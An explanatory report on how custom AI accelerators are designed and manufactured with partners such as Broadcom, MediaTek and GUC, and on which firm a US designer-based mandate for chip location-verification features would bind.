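# Custom AI Chips and Their Design Partners: Who Would Be Responsible for Governance Features

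## How a custom AI chip is made, and what a governance feature is

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic behind neural networks. Companies that need many AI chips can buy merchant chips, which the designer sells to anyone, or order custom accelerators, which are made for one company. The main example of merchant chips is Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), while custom accelerators include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Meta's MTIA. The commissioning firm, which orders the custom chip and sets its purpose, usually hires a design partner, such as Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek, Alchip or Global Unichip (GUC), to do part of the design and often to manage manufacturing. The market researcher TrendForce projects that custom chip sales will rise 45% in 2026 and GPU shipments 16%, according to The Next Web's *Google is building a four-partner chip supply chain to challenge Nvidia*.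 The two figures are only roughly comparable, since one is for sales and the other for shipments.

Some members of the US Congress want AI chips to have features that would let the government check the chips' locations. How some of the draft bills would apply depends on who "designs" the chip. Many companies help make a custom accelerator, and several of them do work that could count as design.

### From specification to tape-out

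The work starts with a specification of what the chip must do and how fast, how much power and area it may use, and how it connects to the rest of the machine. System architects turn this into an architecture, a plan of the chip's main blocks and the links between them, according to Synopsys' *What is ASIC Design?*, an introduction from a large vendor of chip-design software. (An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip with one purpose; custom accelerators are ASICs.) The architects also build performance models to estimate throughput, delay and power. At this point the chip exists only on paper and in simulation, so the commissioning firm can change anything with some rewriting.

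Engineers then write the architecture in a hardware description language such as Verilog, producing register-transfer level (RTL) code, a logical description of how data moves through the circuit. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting circuits against theft and tampering, describes how the designer combines existing in-house blocks with ready-made pieces of circuit design, called IP blocks, from outside vendors. Anyone who can edit the code at this stage can change the chip, and an outside vendor can do so through the block it supplies. *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (2024) lists third-party design houses among the places where an attacker could insert a malicious circuit. An honest partner could use the same access to insert a circuit that a regulator had asked for.

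Alongside this work, engineers verify the design by simulating the code and comparing its behavior with the specification. This mostly produces evidence and a list of bugs. They put in the effort because late errors are expensive. *How the ASIC Design Flow Works From Specification to Final Tape out*, a guide from the training school ChipEdge, estimates that an error found in RTL simulation takes an afternoon of coding to fix, while a functional error found after manufacture can force a "respin" of the chip at full fabrication cost.

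Next, software translates the RTL code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Front-end design is the work from the architecture to the RTL code, though companies differ slightly on where it ends. *From RTL to Silicon*, by the design-services company MosChip, counts the netlist as front-end work too.

Back-end design turns the logical description into a physical layout. Engineers place the gates on the silicon, route the wires and add structures that let a machine test the finished chip. They then check that the layout obeys the foundry's manufacturing rules, matches the intended circuit and stays within its power budget. The ASEEC ASIC Security Group, a university laboratory, describes these final checks. Commissioning firms often hand this stage to a design partner. *Custom ASIC Is No Longer One Market*, by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, treats back-end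 and turnkey work as a separate line of business, with lower margins than the broadest design contracts. Whoever holds the layout can still change the chip, but changing the logic now means repeating part of the layout and most of the checks.

The design stage ends at tape-out, when the firm in charge of the layout sends the finished file, in a format called GDSII, to the foundry. A foundry is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, and the largest is TSMC of Taiwan. According to *SALSy* (2023), a paper on secure layouts, the design team has no control over the chip after this point. That is true of the silicon but not of the chip's keys and firmware, which come later and matter a good deal for governance.

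### From wafer to data center

The foundry prints the layout layer by layer onto silicon wafers, each of which carries many copies of the chip. It could physically alter the design. *SCARF* (2024) considers a rogue engineer at the foundry who adds, replaces or removes circuitry in the layout, and *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) assumes that a fully malicious foundry has almost arbitrary control over the silicon. But both papers are about sabotage. A foundry that keeps to its contract manufactures the layout it received, and it should not add a feature that its customer left out.

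Testing begins while the chips are still on the wafer. The foundry or an OSAT (an outsourced assembly and test company) then cuts up the wafer, mounts the good chips in packages and tests them again. Nobody changes the chip's logic at this stage, but the test equipment has deep access because the chip isn't locked yet.

The locking happens when the keys and fuses are written. A fuse here is a memory cell that can be written only once. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* gives a detailed public account of the procedure. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root of trust, the part of a chip that holds its secret identity key and checks its firmware. Its chips start in a raw state with almost nothing working. A secret token moves them into a test state, which opens all debugging functions, and another moves them into production, which closes those functions. Because fuses record these steps,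 nobody can reverse them. The maker can reopen a faulty chip for diagnosis with a token unique to that chip, but the hardware first erases the owner's stored code, and the chip never goes back into service.

Along the way, the factory gives each chip an identity. In OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, this begins with a unique 256-bit number, written as early as the wafer test. The keys the chip will later use to check its firmware are also added during manufacture. For Caliptra, another open-source root of trust, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* lets the chip's integrator choose the manufacturing stage at which this happens.

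All of this takes place on a factory floor that may belong to neither the commissioning firm nor the design partner. Open Se Cura, an open-source project whose code Google hosts, therefore doesn't trust the foundry or the OSAT with secrets. Only the chip under test and a secure appliance on the factory floor handle them. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon says that secure rooms at a subcontractor, which Infineon considered in 2020 for location tracking, would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. The company settled for writing a cryptographic proof of origin at its own factory. An AI accelerator costs thousands of times as much as a microcontroller, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much the same precautions would add to its price.

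Firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and runs its basic functions, is the part engineers can keep changing for years. The root of trust accepts only firmware with a valid signature, so whoever holds the signing keys controls the chip's later behavior. OpenTitan divides that control between the "silicon creator", who signs an early stage of the firmware, and the "silicon owner", who signs the bootloader and kernel that run after it. Either may manage the root keys for normal operation, according to OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*.

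In the last step, installation, technicians mount the chips on boards and in racks, and the operator connects them to its network. Under the Caliptra scheme, the owner can still change the hardware in the field by burning certain reserved fuses to replace or cancel a key, as Trippel, Munjal and colleagues explain in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*.

### Merchant chips and custom accelerators

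With a merchant chip, one company controls nearly every step that involves a decision. Nvidia leaves fabrication to TSMC and other work to contractors, but it designs its GPUs and, according to its February 2026 annual report, builds full software stacks to run on them. It also controls the certificates that identify its hardware. The external roots of trust in its systems carry certificates that lead back to an Nvidia root certificate, and Nvidia's technical documentation rules out certificates from anyone else. For its switch trays, the units that connect GPUs to one another, the chain of certificates runs from Nvidia's root to a separate issuing authority for each manufacturing facility. A contractor's plant may therefore write the key, but it is certified under Nvidia's authority. Nvidia also makes the first sale, although server makers often make the next one.

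With a custom accelerator, these powers are divided among several companies. According to Jon Peddie Research, which contrasts the arrangement with Nvidia's, Broadcom designs accelerators jointly with the largest cloud companies and then coordinates their fabrication at TSMC. Some commissioning firms depend on outsiders less than others. Amazon bought a chip design house, Annapurna Labs, in 2015, and that unit develops Trainium, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).

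Custom chips also differ in how they are sold. The commissioning firm can keep its accelerators in its own data centers and rent out time on them without ever selling the chips. This distinction is becoming less clear. From 2027, the AI company Anthropic is to get about 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity based on Google's TPU, and Converge Digest reports that this capacity will come through Broadcom, the design partner.

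The split is clearest with the keys. Trippel and colleagues, of Google and Microsoft, describe who does what in three situations. Here the vendor is the company that builds the chip, and the owner is the company that will use it.

| Situation | Writes the chip's secret | Collects the request for an identity certificate | Signs the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor and owner are one company | Owner | Owner | Owner |
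| Vendor builds for an owner | Vendor | Vendor, which sends it to the owner | Owner, when the chip arrives |
| Vendor sells on the open market | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |

The middle row most closely matches a custom accelerator made with a design partner. When the chip leaves the vendor, it contains a secret but has no signed identity, and only the owner can add one. These steps come from guidance for users of one root of trust, and a particular contract may divide them differently.

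### Governance features and the designer

A governance feature is a function in a chip, its firmware or its support systems that lets a regulator verify or limit where or how the chip is used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar concept and stresses that such a mechanism doesn't have to involve new hardware. A change to firmware or drivers may be enough if the chip already has the right security functions.

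Location verification, the feature lawmakers discuss most, checks that a chip is where it is supposed to be, for example by timing its reply to a server at a known place. Attestation is a statement, signed with the chip's secret key, that proves which chip it came from or reports something about the chip's work, such as how much computation a training run used or how many chips took part. Limits on use stop a chip from working without a valid license, in too large a cluster, or outside a permitted area. The last limit, called geofencing, is the most contentious. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that verification gives attackers no real new way in, but that the wrong people could gain control of a power to shut chips down remotely.

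Governments want these features mainly because of smuggling. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. But BIS has no reliable way to know where a chip ends up once it has left the country, according to Burga's *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The same article cites a Center for a New American Security estimate that 100,000 controlled GPUs were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million.

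Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has denied that there is any evidence of diversion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasts his denial with vendors openly selling controlled Nvidia chips at a market in Shenzhen. Later evidence is also hard to reconcile with it. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Its researchers believe they saw only part of the traffic, and the criminal cases suggest the same. Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, reported US charges against three people at the server maker Super Micro over at least $2.5 billion of servers; the group allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. In October 2026, federal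 agents arrested a California businessman over another $300 million of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University policy center, calls the diversion "indisputable".

All of these cases concern GPUs rather than custom accelerators, as one would expect if custom accelerators mostly stay in their owners' data centers. The argument for governance features is therefore based on merchant chips. The proposals nonetheless apply to covered chips, meaning those powerful enough to fall under the US export classification for advanced AI chips, and a custom accelerator can be that powerful.

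The leading proposal is the Chip Security Act, one of three chip-security bills in contention for the Senate's defense bill in November 2026 (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). A June 2026 version (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) would require a security mechanism for covered chips that go abroad. It states that nothing in the text directs the Commerce Department to apply the requirement to a company that fabricates the chips "unless the person also designs" them.

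Such wording leads toward a designer-based mandate, which would require the chip's designer, not the foundry, to provide governance features. This rule is easy to apply to an Nvidia GPU because Nvidia is the designer under any definition. With a custom accelerator, the commissioning firm may write the specification and the architecture, an outside vendor may supply the root of trust, and the design partner may integrate the blocks, produce the layout and place the order with TSMC. It is then unclear which of these firms the mandate would bind.

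## What design partners do and the forms their contracts take

A design partner's share of the design work on a custom accelerator depends on its contract. The most important terms are how complete the design is when the commissioning firm hands it over and whether the partner also arranges and pays for manufacturing. A partner may design nearly all of one customer's chip and only manage the production of another's, so a regulator who knows only the partner's name knows little about its role in a given chip.

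### What counts as a design partner

A design partner does part of the design of a specific chip for another company and is responsible for the result, which may be a netlist, a layout or a tested chip. It normally can't sell that chip to anyone else. A firm that only draws the layout and has no part in manufacturing is also a design partner.

A foundry mainly sells wafers, which made up 86% of TSMC's 2025 revenue (NT$3,273 billion of NT$3,809 billion), according to its *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements*. A licensor of IP blocks sells the same circuit to many chipmakers, who decide what surrounds it. A supplier of design software makes no decisions about the chip. A contract engineer may draw the same layout that a design partner would, but sells working time and takes direction from the commissioning firm, which is responsible for the result.

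TSMC similarly groups the outside companies that help its customers into separate alliances for IP, design software, design centers and what it calls the value chain. According to SemiWiki, a chip-industry site, design centers offer anything from front-end design to physical layout, while value chain companies commonly add assembly, testing and supply-chain management. Alchip and GUC belong to the value chain group, whose members TSMC describes as "independent design service companies".

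One company can fill several of these roles. Synopsys sells both design software and IP blocks, and Broadcom builds its own IP blocks into chips it makes for customers. Whether a company is the design partner therefore depends on its work on a particular chip.

### The handoff points

TSMC's *Alphawave Semi, Custom Silicon*, a profile of one design partner, lists five stages at which a customer can hand over its project: specification, RTL code, netlist, finished layout and production. Alphawave then handles the remaining work, including IP procurement, fabrication, packaging and testing. Alchip offers similar handover points but divides them more finely, for example by accepting a partial specification.

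In a specification handoff, the commissioning firm supplies a written specification and the partner does nearly all the engineering. The partner produces the RTL code, the netlist and the layout. It also supplies the memory interfaces and the SerDes, the circuits that move data on and off the chip at high speed. It may own these blocks or license them from a company such as Synopsys, which lists Alchip among its IP partners. The commissioning firm needs few chip engineers, but it still decides what the chip is for and whether to accept it.

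At an RTL handoff, the commissioning firm's engineers have written the logic, and the partner turns it into gates and then into a layout. The partner usually still supplies the SerDes and memory interfaces, which carry data on and off the chip. These are partly analog circuits, which RTL code can't fully describe, and engineers have to build them for a specific manufacturing process. Even a firm that writes all its own logic may therefore depend on its partner for these interfaces.

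With a netlist handoff, the commissioning firm has also chosen the gates. It must have chosen the SerDes and memory blocks too, since the netlist refers to particular ones, although either side may supply them. The partner still does the layout, deciding where every gate goes. It adds or adjusts some circuitry, for example to distribute the clock signal, but is not expected to change what the chip does.

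In a finished-layout handoff, the commissioning firm draws the layout or pays someone else to draw it, and obtains the interface blocks itself. The company that receives the file only has to get the chip made. Strictly speaking, that company is a production manager for that chip rather than a design partner, even if it is Alchip or GUC.

A firm with a finished layout can also go straight to a foundry. For example, HRL's *MPW General TCs v 1.0* (2025), the standard terms of a small foundry that puts several customers' designs on one wafer, require the buyer to deliver a file that fits its reserved area and passes the foundry's design-rule check. The buyer may change the design until the deadline, and it keeps ownership of its intellectual property. If it misses the deadline, it loses its place on the wafer without a refund. TSMC surely negotiates different terms with its largest customers,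 but the buyer is still responsible for the design.

The handoff point can also vary within one product. Many accelerators now combine several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. For one such product, Google designs the compute die and MediaTek provides the input/output die, according to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026). Each company is the main designer of part of the product.

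### Who buys the wafers and owns the chips

Either the commissioning firm or its design partner can buy the wafers, regardless of the stage at which the design is handed off. The firm can hire a partner to produce a layout from its RTL code, then take the layout back and order the wafers itself. It can also produce the layout itself and let a partner handle everything afterward, including ordering the wafers.

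Chip companies can buy wafers from TSMC and hire OSATs for assembly and testing, an arrangement known as COT (customer-owned tooling), or they can pay an outside company to run the whole chain. AnySilicon's *Understanding TSMC's VCA Program* associates the first arrangement with large companies and the second with small ones, but size is a poor guide for custom accelerators. Until recently Google, one of the largest companies in the world, relied on what Counterpoint Research calls a pure Broadcom turnkey model, in which the partner delivers finished chips.

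Turnkey contracts for the largest accelerators are secret, but one for an earlier AI chip is public. In the *Master ASIC Design, Manufacturing and Product Sales Agreement* (2018), the design-services company VeriSilicon agreed to develop and supply chips for the start-up ThinCI. VeriSilicon engages the foundry and sells ThinCI finished chips at a price per unit. It therefore buys the wafers and, as the seller, holds title until the sale. It also owns the masks (the patterned plates that the foundry uses to print the chip) and the right to manufacture the chip. The agreement allows the customer to supply either a netlist or a finished layout, so these terms would apply at more than one handoff point.

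The price per unit puts most of the yield risk on the partner. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 and holds 60 chips. At a yield of 80%, each working chip costs $417 in silicon; at 60%, it costs $556. A partner that has promised chips at a fixed price absorbs the extra $139. Under the ThinCI contract, an order counts as complete if the number of chips is within 10% of the quantity ordered, and any surplus goes to the customer at no extra charge. The customer, however, takes responsibility for the performance of prototypes it orders before they are fully qualified.

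A commissioning firm that buys wafers directly normally owns them on delivery and bears the loss on every bad chip unless the foundry has promised a minimum yield. In an August 2005 foundry agreement, TSMC (2005) agreed to make undiced wafers for a chip company. The agreement defined the layout and architecture of the customer's circuit separately from the process for making wafers.

If the commissioning firm hands over a specification, RTL or a netlist, the design partner in the usual turnkey arrangement contracts with the foundry, buys the wafers, holds title until sale and bears most of the yield risk. If the firm hands over a finished layout, it takes on all of these responsibilities when it orders directly from the foundry, or the production manager does if the firm hires one.

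A turnkey customer can also pay to take over manufacturing. If ThinCI paid an agreed sum to do this, VeriSilicon would have to hand over the layout files, the masks and the information needed to make the chip. Licenses for other companies' IP blocks might not transfer with them. The takeover would change who orders and owns the chips, but not the chip's design.

### The five main partners

Broadcom, of Palo Alto, California, has the broadest role. Its *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2025, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, describes a platform that combines processor cores, SerDes, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Broadcom outsources most wafer production to foundries including TSMC, and most assembly and testing to TSMC, Amkor and others. It then sells the chips, and in some cases whole racks built around them. It keeps most of its product inventory in a warehouse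 in Malaysia, so a chip it sells to another American company may ship from outside the United States.

Broadcom's filing is ambiguous about who designs these chips. Broadcom offers its platform "for customers to design and develop" custom chips, which makes the customer the designer. But it also describes itself as a company that "designs, develops and supplies" semiconductors, and it counts custom accelerators among its own products.

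For the first quarter of fiscal 2026, Broadcom forecast $8.2 billion in AI chip revenue, including network switches, out of $19.1 billion in total. Because the total also includes software, the company-wide gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) is a poor measure of what Broadcom earns on accelerators. Creative Strategies estimates that margins on custom chip work run from the teens for back-end work to the mid-50s for the broadest contracts. Of these, the broadest contracts best describe Broadcom's work. But a broader contract can also lower the margin. According to Counterpoint Research, Broadcom buys the memory under its turnkey model and adds 15–20% to the price, which is a gross margin of only 13–17% on the memory itself.

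Marvell, of Santa Clara, California, sells custom accelerators alongside networking and optical chips. In December 2024, it announced a five-year agreement with Amazon that covers custom AI products, Ethernet switches and several kinds of chip for data center links (Marvell, 2024). Creative Strategies identifies a business model in which the accelerator alone can lower the supplier's margin, and the deal's profitability depends on the related parts sold with it. Marvell's product range suits that model. Marvell also agreed to run chip-design software on Amazon's cloud, so Amazon hosts some of the design work of its own supplier.

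MediaTek, of Hsinchu, Taiwan, is best known for smartphone chips, so its company-wide revenue and margin are a weak guide to its custom work. Counterpoint Research expects shipments of the Google chips MediaTek works on to grow from about 400,000 in 2026 to nearly 5 million in 2028. That would make MediaTek the second-largest partner after Broadcom, with 26% of shipments of custom server accelerators. Google designs the compute die and buys the memory, so MediaTek should collect less revenue per accelerator than a turnkey supplier would, and its share of shipments will overstate how much of the design it controls.

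Alchip, of Taipei, sells design and production services. It arranges the supply of wafers, package substrates, assembly and testing, according to Alchip's *Cloud giants’ shift to ASICs for cost/performance efficiency* (2026). These services fit the lower-margin back-end and turnkey business that Creative Strategies describes, in which results depend more on when customers' chips enter volume production. A turnkey supplier's revenue includes the cost of the wafers, packaging and testing it buys from others, so its revenue can rise or fall sharply with little change in its design work.

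GUC, also of Hsinchu, publishes the clearest breakdown. GUC's *2026 Annual Shareholders’ Meeting Meeting Handbook* (2026) reports that revenue grew 36% in 2025 to NT$34.1 billion, with NT$25.7 billion from goods and NT$8.4 billion from one-off engineering fees. Gross margin fell from 32.4% to 24.8%, which GUC attributes to a larger share of turnkey work. Quartr's *Global Unichip (3443) Q2 2026 earnings summary* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, turnkey revenue rose 188% from a year earlier, while engineering and IP revenue rose only 11%. Gross margin fell further, to 21.5%, but gross profit rose 47%.

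A low margin can mean that a company does little design, or that it does a lot of design and also buys many wafers. The split between engineering fees and sales of goods is more informative, but it doesn't show who wrote the logic.

GUC's balance sheet also shows that it owned chips in production while its customers financed much of the work. The parent company's inventories rose from NT$2.8 billion to NT$10.1 billion during 2025. At the end of the year, it held NT$7.3 billion in contract liabilities, which are mainly payments customers make before delivery.

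GUC is also the partner with the closest ties to a foundry. TSMC owned 34.84% of its shares in March 2026. Before the shareholders' meeting that May, GUC's chair, vice chair and president all sat on the board as TSMC's representatives. The nominees for the new board were four TSMC representatives, including TSMC's chief financial officer and a vice president of research, and five independent directors, one of them a former TSMC executive. TSMC has far more influence over GUC than an ordinary supplier would, though it doesn't hold a majority of the shares or, formally, of the board.

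This is hard to reconcile with TSMC's description of GUC as an independent design company. GUC is a separate legal person that can sign contracts, own chips and take on legal duties itself. But TSMC is its largest shareholder and also makes advanced chips for it, so GUC would be an awkward choice if a regulator wanted the design partner to act as a check on the foundry or keep a secret from it. A rule that binds designers but exempts foundries could also apply to a company that a foundry strongly influences.

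### What each side can see and change

A partner that starts from a specification can see and change all the logic its own engineers write. A partner that receives RTL gets readable code, so it can find the right place for a new function and add it. A netlist is much harder to understand because it consists of millions of gates without explanatory names or comments, but a skilled team can still edit it. A production manager that receives a finished layout sees only the geometry. To have a security circuit added, it would have to reopen work that its customer considers complete.

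A commissioning firm that receives the final netlist can partly check its partner's work by using software to compare the netlist with the original RTL code and flag differences in the logic. This works less well for blocks the partner supplies, such as SerDes, because the partner may keep their inner workings secret. Under its contract with VeriSilicon, ThinCI needed VeriSilicon's written consent to reverse engineer its own finished chip. The contract also barred VeriSilicon from reverse engineering ThinCI's material.

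Confidentiality terms restrict access further. Each side must keep the other's source code in locked facilities, limit access to people who need it and record who has used it. The existence of the agreement is also confidential. The partner sees what the customer supplies for the job and has no general right to the customer's AI models, data center plans or firmware keys. The foundry needs the complete layout, but not the specification, the RTL code or the customer's software. If the partner places the order, the foundry may not need to know the partner's terms with the customer either.

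The ThinCI contract's secrecy terms allow disclosures that a court or government agency requires. The contract also lets VeriSilicon make engineering changes that the customer didn't request, if they are needed to satisfy government standards and protect the integrity of the product, system or data. VeriSilicon needs the customer's consent for changes that merely cut costs, but the clause on these mandatory changes doesn't require consent. After such a change, the customer must make reasonable efforts to install replacement chips.

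A location-verification rule might well count as a government standard. It is less clear that the feature would also protect "integrity", and the clause can be read as requiring both. The commissioning firm can also seek the feature by filing a change request, which VeriSilicon must accept unless the change would substantially alter the nature or scope of the job. VeriSilicon then has ten business days to estimate the delay and the extra fee. Either company could therefore start the process of adding a governance feature under this contract. But this is a single 2018 agreement with a start-up, and a large cloud company could probably insist on approving every change.

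The table shows the usual position under each contract form. "Alter" means being able in practice to change the design before tape-out, whether or not the contract permits it.

| Form | Specify | Alter | Order wafers | Ship finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification handoff, turnkey | Commissioning firm sets the requirements; partner fills in the details | Partner, at every level | Partner | Partner, or the customer's carrier if it collects at the factory |
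| RTL handoff, turnkey | Commissioning firm | Commissioning firm in the code; partner in the code, netlist and layout | Partner | Partner, or the customer's carrier |
| Netlist handoff, turnkey | Commissioning firm | Commissioning firm in the logic; partner in the layout and, with difficulty, the logic | Partner | Partner, or the customer's carrier |
| Finished layout to a production manager | Commissioning firm | Commissioning firm; production manager only by reopening the layout | Production manager | Production manager, or the customer's carrier |
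| Finished layout straight to the foundry | Commissioning firm | Commissioning firm | Commissioning firm | Commissioning firm, through its OSAT |

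## Who does what on Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft chips

The largest design contracts are secret, so outsiders have to piece together who does what from earnings calls, securities filings, analysts and the trade press. Executives' statements are the best evidence because executives risk lawsuits if they mislead investors about what their company ships, though they tend to play up their company's share of the work. Analysts give far more detail but rarely name their sources. Much of the press coverage repeats a few reports from Taiwanese newspapers, and several outlets got one important fact about Google's chips backward.

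The division of work differs from program to program, and even between two chips of the same generation.

### Google's TPU through Ironwood

Broadcom was Google's only outside design partner for the TPU from 2015 until MediaTek joined for the eighth generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. *Ironwood chetyorka*, by the analyst Jon Peddie, describes how the companies divide the work on Ironwood, the seventh generation. Google leads the core architecture. Broadcom helps develop it, turns Google's specifications into a design that a foundry can make, supplies the SerDes, and coordinates fabrication and packaging with TSMC. This is close to a specification handoff, though it is uncertain how much of the RTL code each company writes.

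Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, gave a similar account on a September 2026 earnings call, transcribed in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. He said that Broadcom was developing future TPUs "with Google" and contributing SerDes, links between chips, memory integration, and advanced packaging. He also took credit for speed "from product definition to production", which suggests that Broadcom joins each project early. He didn't list the circuits that do the arithmetic, which fits Peddie's view that Google leads on the core. But Tan was explaining why Google would find it hard to leave Broadcom, so his account was partly a sales pitch.

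Broadcom probably also buys the memory for the TPUs it supplies, as Counterpoint Research believes. On the same call, Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, said that the growing memory content of Broadcom's custom accelerators was lowering its gross margin. That would be odd if the customers bought the memory themselves. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported from the call that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to customers, but this may only mean that Broadcom doesn't manufacture it.

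The partnership will last well beyond Ironwood. In an April 2026 securities filing, Broadcom disclosed a long-term agreement to "develop and supply" future generations of TPUs, and a second agreement to supply networking and other components for Google's racks "through up to 2031". Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026) also applied the 2031 date to the chips, but the filing gives that date only for the components agreement, so it is less clear how long Google has committed to buying TPUs from Broadcom.

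The date MediaTek joined Google's TPU work is less clear. In March 2025, the news site The Information reported that Google would work with MediaTek on a TPU due in 2026, partly because MediaTek charged less than Broadcom and had strong ties to TSMC. TrendForce's *Google Reportedly Teams Up with MediaTek for 7th-Gen TPU* (2025), citing Taiwan's Economic Daily News, added that Google would lead the design and MediaTek would supply the input/output (I/O) module, which handles traffic between the main processor and the devices around it. Broadcom, by contrast, helps develop the core of the TPUs it works on.

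Those early reports placed the MediaTek chip in the seventh generation, Ironwood. Peddie (2026), in *MediaTek's AI bets diverge across markets*, still describes MediaTek as the designer of Ironwood's SerDes die. This is doubtful for the Ironwood chips that Broadcom delivers. Google released Ironwood in November 2025, but MediaTek's first AI accelerator was not due to enter mass production until the fourth quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *MediaTek Advances 400G SerDes on 2nm* (2026). Counterpoint Research also regards the eighth generation as Google's first major step away from Broadcom's turnkey model.

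The confusion may come from a name change. TrendForce's *MediaTek Reportedly Secures Google v7e, v8e TPU Orders* (2025) listed two MediaTek projects, and MediaTek's current plans also include two, which analysts now assign to the eighth and ninth generations. The chip once called v7e is therefore probably the one Google launched as TPU 8t. Peddie's version isn't impossible, because MediaTek could have licensed a SerDes circuit for Ironwood without producing any chips itself.

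### The eighth generation and its successors

In April 2026 Google announced two eighth-generation chips, the TPU 8t for training AI models and the TPU 8i for inference (running trained models). Tom's Hardware, The Next Web and Wccftech's *Google Splits TPUv8 Strategy Into Two Chips* all reported that Broadcom was designing the training chip and MediaTek the inference chip.

Broadcom's chip is the 8i and MediaTek's is the 8t, not the other way around. In September, Tan said that Broadcom had begun production shipments of the 8i to Google, ahead of "the MediaTek version v8t", which had started earlier. As chief executive, he is unlikely to be mistaken about which chip Broadcom ships. Counterpoint Research and GMT8 Press's summary of press reports, *"Double supplier" strategy formed?* (2026), also assign the 8t to MediaTek. The Next Web also expected both chips in late 2027 on TSMC's 2-nanometer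 process, but the 8i was already in production by the summer of 2026, and Tom's Hardware places both chips on the 3-nanometer process.

The mix-up matters because the 8i is the chip Broadcom plans to deliver to Anthropic in 2027. A regulator who relied on the early press reports would look to a Taiwanese partner for that chip instead of Broadcom, an American company.

Google seems to do more of the work on the 8t, since Counterpoint Research credits it with that chip's compute die and memory purchases, and MediaTek with the I/O die. GMT8 Press adds that MediaTek may provide "backend design services (i.e. packaging)" and that TSMC makes and packages the chip. Packaging is a different job from back-end design, so it is uncertain who laid out Google's compute die. MediaTek's general offer is compatible with either answer, since its website invites customers to let it architect the whole chip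 or to bring their own accelerator design.

GMT8 Press credits Broadcom with designing the 8i's inference cores. That would be a larger role than the one Peddie describes for Broadcom on Ironwood, where Google leads the architecture. But the claim is a single line in a secondhand summary and may only mean that Broadcom again implemented Google's architecture in silicon.

In November 2026, Google introduced two more configurations of its eighth-generation TPU systems because customers wanted protection for sensitive data during processing and more capacity for large workloads, according to EconoTimes' *Google Adds Two TPU Systems for Sensitive Data and Large AI Workloads* (2026). Google apparently decides which security functions its TPU systems offer, whichever partner helped with the chip.

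Some of the packaging is moving from TSMC to Intel. An accelerator's dies and memory share one package and need very dense wiring between them. TSMC's method, CoWoS, usually runs this wiring through a layer beneath all the dies. Intel's method, EMIB, embeds small silicon bridges where neighboring dies meet. CoWoS capacity is short. According to Peddie's publication, MediaTek says it supports both methods.

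MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai, confirmed on an earnings call at the end of July 2026 that the company's AI accelerator program uses EMIB-T, a newer version of Intel's EMIB packaging, according to TrendForce. It is mostly analysts and reporters who have identified the customer as Google. Liu (2026), in *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification*, described Google's adoption of EMIB as confirmed, and TrendForce cited earlier reports that Intel had won orders to package about 3 million TPUs. In April, Counterpoint Research expected the first chip with this packaging to reach mass production in late 2027 at the earliest. TSMC would still make the silicon, but Intel, an American company, would then package it.

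Most accounts place that chip in the ninth generation, although Counterpoint Research calls it v8e. *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* (Liu, 2026) reports that MediaTek expects to start mass production in the first quarter of 2028. EconoTimes' *MediaTek-Linked Google TPU v9 Project May Ship in First Quarter of 2028* (2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper report that revisions to a component called Core A would force MediaTek to spend about three weeks adjusting its own Core B and I/O designs. If this is right, MediaTek now designs more than the I/O die, and someone else, presumably Google, designs Core A. Mujtaba's *Google Taps MediaTek to Build TPUv9 “Triggerfish”* also credits MediaTek with a ninth-generation chip that combines a CPU and a compute die, but it assigns the eighth-generation chips to the wrong partners.

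Investors quoted in the Taiwanese report expect an initial tape-out in January 2027 and a production tape-out in the second quarter. If they are right, the companies have only a short time left to change this chip's circuitry.

The partners for Google's tenth-generation TPU are less certain. *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026) reported in August that Google's list of TPU partners was expanding. MediaTek is developing a faster SerDes for the second half of 2027. Industry sources told Taiwan's Commercial Times that MediaTek would need it to compete for this work.

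Marvell may be one of the additional partners. In April 2026, The Next Web reported that it was in talks with Google over a memory processing unit and another TPU for inference. Google reportedly planned to make nearly two million of the memory units. But Wccftech noted that neither of the eighth-generation TPUs was Marvell's. The Next Web also counted Intel as a design partner, but for server processors and networking chips, not for the TPU.

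### TPUs outside Google's data centers

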